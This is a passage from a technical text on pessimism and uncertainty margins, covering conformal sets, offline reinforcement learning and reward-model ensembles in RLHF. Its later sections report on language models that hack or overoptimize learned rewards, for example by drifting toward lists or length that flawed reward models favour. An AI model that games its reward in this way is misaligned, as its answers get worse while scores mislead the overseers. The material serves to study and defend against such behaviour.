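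Validation can also show that a margin is unnecessary. Lam and Qian tried a distributionally robust method, which guards against every distribution in a chosen family. (Some methods for learned rewards define the family with KL divergence.) Theirs contained every distribution whose mean and covariance lay within a confidence region. The recommended region gave a value of 1.83. Validation shrank the region to a single point, which raised the value to 2.73, and every plan still met the requirement. The confidence region had added a second margin to one that was already too large, because the method assumes the worst distribution with a given mean and covariance. For a 90% requirement, that means leaving room for 3 standard deviations, when normal data need only 1.28. Tuning could remove only the second margin, so the value stayed well below the tuned ellipsoid's 4.43.

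### Conformal uncertainty sets

In recent work, the set can depend on the case. A hospital may be sure about one patient's diagnosis and unsure about another's, and a single set for both would be too large for the first or too small for the second. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets around the output of any predictive model. The designer chooses a score for how badly a prediction misses, computes it on held-out cases, and includes every outcome whose score is below a high percentile of the held-out scores. If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains the true outcome with at least the stated probability.

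This guarantee is weaker than Hong and colleagues' because it holds only on average over the held-out samples the designer might have drawn. With 59 held-out cases and a 95% target, the conformal set extends to the 57th-smallest score, while Hong and colleagues' set extends to the largest. A conformal set built from a single sample has only a 57% chance of covering at least 95% of future cases, compared with just over 95% for the larger set.

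The shape of the set still determines how much value is lost to protection. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) bounds this loss in terms of prediction quality and the geometry of the score. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fits sets with flat faces to the decision problem. A designer who tries several scores and keeps the one that leads to the best decisions is again selecting on data, but the usual guarantee requires a score fixed before calibration.

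Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* that the guaranteed coverage drops if the designer picks the best of several models on the same cases that determine the size of the set. The reduction grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. Going from 10 models to 1,000 makes it only about 50% larger, and it disappears as the data grow. A designer could offset it by aiming for higher coverage from the start.

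Splitting the data avoids the loss of coverage but leaves fewer cases for sizing the set. Bao and colleagues offer a third option, F-CROMS, which includes the selection in constructing the set and keeps the full guarantee without a split. Their simpler method loses a little coverage but takes less computation.

### Errors outside the set

None of these guarantees applies to errors that the set or its assumptions leave out. In the knapsack problem, suppose one faulty scale recorded all the weights, and its percentage error is the same for every item and equally likely to be anywhere from −10% to 10%. Each weight stays within its range, but the errors no longer cancel. With Γ = 37, the plan has room for a common error of about 2.7%, so it is overloaded more than a third of the time rather than 0.55%. Full protection would still work, but if the scale could be wrong by up to 20%, even the fully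 protected plan would fail a quarter of the time.

The search can also undermine the bound for Γ, which assumes that errors are symmetric. Items with understated weights look like better value, so the planner tends to choose them. The true weights of the chosen items are then above their estimates more often than below. Soyster's full protection avoids this problem because it relies only on the ranges being right.

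Uncertainty sets learned from data instead assume that future cases will resemble past ones. If the scale develops a fault after the planner has collected the data, held-out cases from before the fault can't reveal it.

Limiting how often a plan fails doesn't limit how badly it fails. A plan that stays within its limit in 95% of cases may exceed it in the rest by a little or by a factor of ten. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the size of the violation for the scenario approach.

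## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

A planner with a list of past weights can work out how any selection of items would have done. Records of past decisions are less useful because they contain only the results of actions people took. For example, a hospital's files can't show how a patient would have done on a different drug.

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a *policy* from such records without trying anything new. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, or *state*. In the hospital, the state would be the patient's condition and the action a treatment. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, and a policy's value is its expected total reward. The dataset of states, actions and rewards is fixed and was produced by some earlier policy, so many methods are pessimistic and rank actions by a low estimate of their value.

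### Why rarely tried actions look best

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the problem to datasets that cover the available actions unevenly. The optimizer's curse is largest for the options with the least data. Suppose ten options are all worth zero, and each observation has a standard deviation of 1. Nine options have 100 observations each and the tenth has one. The tenth will have the highest average about 44% of the time, and when it does, that average will be about 0.9 too high. When one of the other nine has the highest average, it will be only about 0.15 too high.

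Sequences of decisions make this worse. A standard method estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. If the best-looking next action is a rare one with an inflated estimate, the error passes back to the previous step and then to earlier ones. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) notes that an ordinary reinforcement learner would correct such errors by trying the action. An offline learner can't, so its training drifts toward actions whose values it overestimates.

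### Checking a policy without running it

Deployment is the final test of a policy, but designers usually want to check it beforehand. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) recommend estimating the new policy's value from past data, as traders do when they backtest a strategy.

Importance sampling, the simplest unbiased method, weights each recorded sequence of decisions by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that a designer can choose a policy this way and then audit it on held-out data, much as in ordinary machine learning. Companies already do this when each case involves only one decision.

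The method can fail even on trivial problems when each case involves many decisions. Suppose there is one state and two actions, the old policy chose between them with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. Over 20 decisions, only about one recorded sequence in a million matches the new policy. A dataset of 10,000 sequences has a 99% chance of containing no match, and the estimate is then zero regardless of the policy's true value. Jiang and Xie describe alternatives that estimate the value of each action in each state. These can handle long sequences, but they rely on assumptions about the form of the value function, and an audit that uses the same wrong assumption as training can repeat the error.

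Held-out data has the same gaps as the training data because the same policy produced both. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) therefore suggests measuring coverage before deploying a new policy and keeping the existing one if coverage is poor.

### A choice between two options

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. Option A has averaged 0.70 over 10,000 trials, and option B has averaged 0.95 over 4. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower confidence bound of

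average − √(ln 20 / 2n),

where n is the number of trials. The allowance is 0.012 for A and 0.61 for B, so the lower bounds are 0.69 and 0.34. A *greedy* rule, which takes the highest average, picks B. A pessimistic rule that uses the lower bounds picks A.

A designer could also subtract only a fraction c of each allowance. The choice flips from B to A when

0.70 − 0.012c = 0.95 − 0.612c,

which gives c = 0.42. Any penalty above 42% of the full allowance leads to A.

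The four trials leave B's true value very uncertain. Choosing A gives up 0.20 if that value is 0.90, but avoids a loss of 0.30 if it is 0.40.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend this rule to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), handles tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It works backwards from the end, where the remaining value is zero. At each step, it does the following.

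1. For every state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty that is larger when the dataset has fewer relevant records.
3. Clip the result to the possible range, from zero to the number of steps remaining.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
5. Record that result as the value of the state, for use in the step before.

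The penalties have to be large enough that, with high probability, they exceed the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. If they are, the policy's expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 × the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path,

averaged over the states that the best policy would visit.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof for a single decision in a footnote, in three steps. The chosen option is worth at least its lower bound. That lower bound is at least as high as the best option's, because the rule chooses the option with the highest lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true value, because the estimate can be too low by one penalty and the rule subtracts another.

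In the two-option example, the loss is at most 0.024 if A is better and at most 1.22 if B is better. The second bound is uninformative when rewards can't exceed 1.

### What the data must cover

The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy visits. Gaps elsewhere don't weaken it, because the penalty keeps the algorithm away from poorly covered actions. The learned policy can be much better than the one that produced the data. If doctors usually gave a poor treatment but gave the best one often enough to measure its effects, PEVI can find the best one.

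Without pessimism, proofs have typically needed the data to cover much more. Yin and colleagues list the usual coverage assumptions from strongest to weakest. The strongest requires the data to include every action in every reachable state. The weakest, which they consider about the least one can assume, requires only the states that one optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there.

A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a given state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. If the best policy takes some action in half of all cases but the data contains it in only 1%, the ratio is at least 50. According to Steier's survey, the amount of data needed typically grows in proportion to this ratio. If the best policy relies on an action missing from the data, the ratio is infinite, and no method can reliably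 find an improvement without further assumptions.

Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this general form in the worst case, but their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor β, which sets the size of the penalty. When there are finitely many states and actions, the penalty for taking an action in a given state at a given step is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times that combination appears in the data. The proof sets β to the product of an unspecified constant, the number of state-action pairs, the number of steps and a logarithmic term.

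This penalty is far too large for practical use. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 100,000 recorded sequences, β is about 900 at 95% confidence if the unknown constant is 1. Even an action that appeared at the same point in every sequence would get a penalty of 2.9, although the reward for a single step is at most 1.

Part of the excess comes from reusing data. PEVI estimates each step from the same records that determined the values of later steps, so the penalty has to cover the dependence between them. Jin and colleagues also give a version that splits the records into H parts and uses a different part for each step. Splitting replaces d, the number of state-action pairs, with √d in β, but leaves each estimate with only 1/H of the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this multiplies the penalty by √(H/d), a reduction of about 30% in the example.

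Later work has tightened the theory. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best methods for problems with finitely many states and actions use data as efficiently as possible, even when data is scarce. These methods estimate how the environment works and then plan with the estimate. The monograph adds that equally sharp results exist only for fairly basic settings, which leaves out most uses of neural networks.

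### Conservative Q-Learning

With a neural network, there is no simple count of how often an action appeared in a state. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead changes how the network learns Q, its estimate of an action's value. The training loss is

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × squared prediction error.

The first term lowers Q for actions the new policy favours and raises it for actions in the data. The coefficient α sets the degree of pessimism.

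*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the resulting gap between estimated and true value as a chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. For a single decision without estimation error, the gap is

α × Σ π(a) × (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1),

where π(a) is the probability that the new policy takes action a, and π₀(a) is the share of the records in which the old policy took it. If the old policy took one action 90% of the time and another 10%, a new policy that always takes the common action gets a penalty of 0.11α. One that always takes the rare action gets 9α. Copying the old policy costs nothing.

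Unlike a confidence bound, this penalty depends on each option's share of the data, not on the amount of data. In the two-option example, always choosing B gets a penalty of about 2,500α, so any α above 0.0001 makes A look better. If the dataset were a thousand times larger, with 10 million trials of A, 4,000 of B and the same averages, the lower confidence bound for B would rise to 0.93, and B would clearly be the better choice. CQL's penalty would still be about 2,500α, so with α = 0.001 the estimated value of always choosing B would be −1.55.

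Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the estimated value of the policy below its true value, and that the required α falls as data accumulates. But their formula includes constants that designers rarely know, so in practice they have to tune α. Trying each value in the real environment would defeat the purpose of learning offline. Comparing the values on held-out data brings back the optimizer's curse and the difficulty of evaluating long sequences.

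On many benchmark tasks, CQL earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods. On several datasets of human demonstrations, it was the only method tested that did better than imitating the data. Some pessimism was clearly useful on these tasks, although CQL also had other advantages over the earlier methods.

### How much pessimism is right?

Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that pessimism is the best choice in general. They study a single decision among k options, with a fixed number of observations of each. Their rules choose the option with the highest value of

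average + a/√n.

The rule is pessimistic when a is negative, greedy when a = 0, and *optimistic* when a is positive. An optimistic rule favours options with little data. This is standard when a learner can keep experimenting, since trying an uncertain option yields information, but it seems to have no purpose offline.

Yet all three rules are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss, as long as a stays within the range of a normal confidence bound. Their worst-case loss shrinks with the square root of the number of observations of the least-tried option. That option might be excellent or terrible, and no rule can protect against both.

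The rules differ on particular problems.

| Options with plenty of data | Pessimistic rule | Greedy rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good one, but not all the bad ones | Chooses well | May choose a bad, rarely tried option | Tends to choose a bad, rarely tried option |
| All the bad ones, but none of the good ones | Chooses a bad option | May miss the good options | Chooses well |
| A good one and everything worse | Chooses well | Chooses well | Chooses well |

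Simulations with 100 options supported this. Pessimism performed best when the dataset contained many trials of the best or tenth-best option and few of the others, while optimism performed best when the best option, or the best ten, had few trials and the rest had many. The greedy rule is a compromise. In the proof, Xiao and colleagues construct two mirror-image problems, one favouring pessimism and the other optimism, and the greedy rule has the smallest possible loss for someone who might face either.

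No rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which another minimax-optimal rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor, given enough data.

One argument for pessimism is that the cases that favour it are more common than those that favour optimism. Suppose m options, picked at random, have plenty of data. Under Xiao and colleagues' limits on the loss, optimism can match pessimism only if those are the m worst options. That happens half the time when one of two options is well measured, but only once in 252 cases when five of ten are. In simulations of actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

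Real datasets are rarely random in this way. Doctors tend to use treatments they believe in, which favours pessimism if their beliefs are roughly right. Pessimism works against a promising new drug that few patients have taken.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that favors pessimism. It divides a rule's loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues could call pessimism optimal because their lower bound divides by a similar quantity.

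However, the criterion comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it allows large losses when the best option has little data, which is the case where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues describe the criterion only as a characterization of pessimism.

Prior knowledge can also guide the choice. Suppose the true values of options like A and B are normally distributed around 0.5, and single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best estimate for B is 0.64, so A is better at 0.70. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the best estimate for B is 0.79, so B is better. The right penalty depends on how much the options' true values differ, as it did in Hu and Tang's rule for adopting changes to a language model's instructions.

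The choice of rule also depends on the fallback. Xiao and colleagues measure loss against the best option, so missing an improvement counts as much as an equally large failure. But if A is the treatment already in use, a hospital may care more about avoiding a drop below 0.70 than about finding something better, and a pessimistic rule suits that preference.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism is a margin against sampling error, but it can also protect against a wrong reward. The main example in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. Li and colleagues trained it offline with three false rewards: zero for everything, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that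 produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer. The effect appeared with five algorithms, including CQL, on dozens of datasets.

A small grid world shows how this can happen. The agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped when the earlier policy touched lava, but the policy could stay at the key indefinitely, so the longest paths in the data lead to the key. PEVI assigns the lowest possible value to anything outside the recorded data, so it avoids paths where the recording stops. It learned to go to the key under all three false rewards, while a policy that imitated the data failed.

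Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it had to maximize the given reward while staying in situations the data covers. They call this a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour only if two conditions hold.

The first requirement is enough pessimism to keep the agent within the data. Suppose a reversed reward gives −1 at every step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Staying within the data forever is then worth −100, so the agent will prefer to leave unless the algorithm values everything outside the data at less than −100.

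The second is a helpful bias in the data, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and does well on the false reward also does well on the true one. This bias is common where people stop recording after a failure or allow only competent operators. The result is then good if either the reward is right or the data has this bias. If the data contains only safe states, the policy will also mostly stay in safe states, whatever the reward.

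The bias can also produce behaviour the designer doesn't want. Suppose a hospital's records end when patients recover and go home, and a pessimistic algorithm treats whatever would come next as unknown. The longest records belong to patients who stayed ill, so the algorithm would favour treatments that keep people in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that with a harmful bias, even training on the correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour. A policy can avoid any penalty for leaving the data and still do badly if the data contains mostly bad conduct.

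Broader data can raise the value of the best policy an algorithm can learn from a correct reward, but it also gives the algorithm more opportunity to exploit a wrong one. Designers who distrust a learned reward model can also apply pessimism to the reward itself.

These results also make benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a pessimistic algorithm may do well without learning much from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on false rewards as a control.

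### Setting the penalty from data

CQL applies the same coefficient to every state, although some states have far more data than others. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) tries to match pessimism to the uncertainty in each state. The method builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which values a state using only the actions recorded there. A setting τ determines how much weight the better actions get. At τ = 0.5, the state's value is the average over the recorded actions, and it approaches the value of the best one as τ approaches 1.

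UNIQ trains three groups of three value networks and measures how much the networks in one group disagree about each state. It also holds out 20% of the data and measures how inconsistent the estimated values of successive states are with the recorded rewards. It sets τ by comparing the disagreement with the 90th percentile of this inconsistency. When the disagreement is far below that percentile, τ is close to its maximum, usually 0.9. When the two are equal, τ is 0.7, and when the disagreement is twice as large, τ is almost 0.5.

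The yardstick comes from conformal prediction, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the policy. The guarantee covers prediction errors on new records from the same dataset, whereas τ depends on disagreement between networks, and the new policy may visit different states. Upadhyay acknowledges that the yardstick only puts different tasks on a common scale.

The table gives average scores on nine simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Upadhyay describes the methods ReBRAC and EDAC as needing more computation.

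| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 50.4 |
| CQL | 78.3 |
| IQL | 81.6 |
| UNIQ | 85.2 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 |
| EDAC | 92.9 |

UNIQ beat IQL on all nine tasks, by 0.1 to 8.1 points, but its margin is still chosen by hand. When it estimates the value of the next state, it subtracts κ times the disagreement between networks, and Upadhyay set κ to 0 for two tasks and 0.5 for the other seven. Tests on four tasks, with one training run each, measured the effect of κ. The "replay" dataset contains everything recorded while an earlier policy was learning, so its coverage is uneven.

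| κ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Hopper, replay | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |

Increasing κ from 0 to 1 raised the score by almost ten points on one Hopper dataset and lowered it by 44 on the other, although both use the same simulated robot. Upadhyay reports an average of 59.4 when κ varies by task, but the scores listed for three of the four tasks match the row for κ = 1 instead of the row for the stated setting, 0.5. The table's scores for the stated settings average 57.2, slightly below the result with no penalty.

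These tests also give little support for adapting τ to each state. With κ fixed at 1, replacing the adaptive τ with a constant lowered the score on three tasks but raised it by 18 points on the Hopper replay data, and the average rose from 48 to 49.

The main scores are hard to reconcile with these tests. On the Hopper replay data, UNIQ averaged 101.6 over three runs in the main comparison but scored 59.3 in the test of the full method, which used the first of the same three random seeds. If the runs were otherwise identical, the other two seeds would have to average about 123, higher than any score in the comparison. A caption describes the main scores as "on best", which may mean the best point in each training run. If so, the optimizer's curse would inflate UNIQ's scores, and selection could explain some or all of its 3.6-point advantage over IQL. Upadhyay also ran no control with false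 rewards, although the tasks come from the same benchmark collection in which Li and colleagues found the survival instinct.

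## Uncertainty penalties on learned reward models

Pessimistic offline methods give low values to actions that the data rarely contains. Designers can likewise lower a learned reward model's scores wherever the model is likely to be wrong. The margin is then a separate deduction for each answer, unlike HC-RLHF's single allowance on the average cost. To find where the reward model is unreliable, designers usually train several reward models and look for disagreement, but this can't reveal mistakes that all of them make.

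### Reward overoptimization

When a language model trains against a reward model for long enough, its answers often get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and used the gold model as the audit.

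They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. They also compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

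d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain this decline, because a higher proxy score would then still mean a higher expected gold score. A different kind of error must cause it, such as the kind described by the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

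A common defence is the KL penalty used in RLHF. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far the model should move for a given amount of data. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A policy with divergence K, trained on M comparisons, can then gain at most

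σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling and may exploit the proxy's errors. A hundred times as much data therefore justifies only about 4.6 more units of divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. But p is a stylized quantity that designers can't easily measure, so the result is a better guide to how the limit should grow than to where it should start.

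### Combining several reward models

A limit on divergence restricts good and bad changes alike. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to target the unreliable scores. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

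Suppose the five members score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The mean is 2, the minimum is −2, and the variance is 4, so the third rule gives 0 when λ = 0.5. The mean includes no margin, and one score that is far too high can raise it. Taking the minimum prevents overestimates as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate, but one mistakenly low score can give a good answer a low reward.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxy models with up to 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble's scores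 led to some when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. In this case, the uncertainty penalty replaced most of the KL penalty, a less targeted margin that lowered performance more.

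The variance among the members helps explain why. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, as the language model found answers that only some members overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Coste and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best, which may slightly overstate the result. The choice probably matters little, since most reasonable values worked well. A bigger limitation is that they simulated annotator error with random label flips, which don't teach reward models a consistent wrong preference. Human annotators may consistently favour, say, longer answers, and every ensemble member would then learn that preference.

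### Errors that the members share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

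This makes pretraining a useful source of diversity. The results below are from best-of-n with the largest reward models, for summaries of Reddit posts. A win means an even larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting model.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

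The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and the minimum was worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smaller reward models.

The minimum is also vulnerable to offsets between members. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so one member may score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do. The minimum would then always be that member's score, and the other four would have no influence. The offset would also inflate the variance, though equally for every answer to that prompt. To reduce such offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

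The members of each ensemble shared errors even when they were pretrained differently, and training exploited those errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts. In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect.

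Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes answers away from that data, to where the ensemble's members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The model that scores the results can share the ensembles' errors as well. Here, the larger reward model used for scoring was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When a separate language model judged the answers instead, it detected more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

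Models from different companies may not be independent enough to check one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one leaderboard and found that every pair, when both were wrong, agreed more often than chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern among language models used as judges. On RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among different versions of Gemini. The correlation was 0.07 for pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model, so adding a weaker judge can increase independence more than adding another strong one.

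A short calculation shows what such a correlation does to an ensemble. If each member's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the mean of k members has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.42 and five members, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is 0.54v, where v is the error variance of a single member. This is slightly worse than with two independent members. Even an unlimited number of members would leave 0.42v, which is worse than with three independent ones. The expected variance among the members is v × (1 − ρ), or 0.58v, so a penalty based on disagreement doesn't reflect the 42% of error variance that the members share. The correlation of 0.42 comes from right-or-wrong verdicts, and reward scores may behave differently, but the formula applies to any correlation.

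An error common to all judges can affect the choice by favouring one answer over another. In Hu and Tang's analysis of self-improvement, by contrast, an error common to all candidates was harmless because it couldn't affect which one won. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all judges shifts the ensemble's mean without creating any disagreement, and concludes that low disagreement is "not a certificate of external correctness".

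### Deriving the penalty from the KL coefficient

Coste and colleagues set λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They start from a probability distribution p over the reward that an answer might truly deserve, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution, Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The robust reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

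minimum over Q of (average reward under Q + β × KL(Q, p)) = −β × ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the reward and E is the average under p. The adversary's best choice shifts probability toward low rewards, in proportion to exp(−r/β).

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] is exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the robust reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance-penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β). The other two rules are limiting cases. The robust reward approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can do less, and approaches the minimum as β shrinks toward zero.

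A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, while a confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. With β = 0.1 in the formula, the variance penalty is smaller than the deduction from a 95% one-sided bound when the disagreement σ is below about 0.33. Above that point it is larger, and the gap widens as σ grows.

Hahami and colleagues propose setting the strength of the uncertainty penalty with the β that already controls KL regularization, so the designer has no extra number to tune. Changing the units of reward, for example by multiplying all the rewards and β by ten, also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, whereas a penalty with a fixed λ would become ten times as strong relative to the rewards.

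β sets the strength of two separate penalties, one on the language model for moving away from its starting point and one on the adversary for distorting the reward. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these strengths "need not coincide" and say they tie them for simplicity. Strengthening KL regularization therefore also restrains the adversary, which weakens the uncertainty penalty. That might be reasonable, since a model close to its starting point produces fewer unfamiliar answers, but a designer who distrusts the reward model may want stronger KL regularization and a stronger uncertainty penalty.

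The rule can also give penalties far from those that have worked. With Coste and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.01, it would set λ to 50, which is 500 times the value of 0.1 they used when they tracked the variance during reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-tuned λ may compensate for ensembles whose spread doesn't match their true uncertainty. They report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the derived value works better.

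Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the objective in which uncertainty raises the reward, to μ + σ²/(2β) in the normal case, so the mathematics does not require a penalty. The penalty comes from assuming an adversary, and the justification for it has to be that optimization selects for the reward model's mistakes.

### When the normal formula fails

Suppose ten reward models score an answer. Eight give it 1 and two give it −1, perhaps because only those two have noticed a serious flaw. The mean is 0.6. With β = 0.1, the exact robust reward is

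−0.1 × ln(0.8 × e⁻¹⁰ + 0.2 × e¹⁰) ≈ −0.84.

The two low scores almost completely determine the result. The sample variance is 0.71, so the normal formula gives 0.6 − 0.71/0.2, or about −2.96, even though no member scored the answer below −1. Dividing by ten instead of nine when computing the variance gives −2.6.

| β | Exact robust reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
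| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −34.96 |

For large β the two agree. For moderate β the normal formula gives a value that is slightly too high, because it ignores the skew in the scores. Once β falls below about 0.22, the formula's value is lower than the lowest score. At β = 0.1, an answer that all ten members scored −2 would beat this one because identical scores have zero variance, even though every member scored this one higher. A language model trained with this reward could learn to give reliably bad answers.

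The exact formula can't make this mistake, since its value always lies between the lowest score and the mean. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact one depends heavily on a few low scores when β is small and tends to be too optimistic when the sample contains none. But the normal formula uses the variance, which is also hard to estimate. With five members and normal scores, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Optimization will also favour answers on which the members happen to agree, so the optimizer's curse affects the penalty as well as the score.

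Designers can also estimate the distribution with reward models that predict both a mean and a variance, or with Bayesian approximations that need only one model (*RewardUQ*, 2026). With any method, the formula can only account for uncertainty that the estimated distribution contains.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If reward models make the same mistakes far from their training data, a designer can penalize that distance directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this for best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward before it picks an answer.

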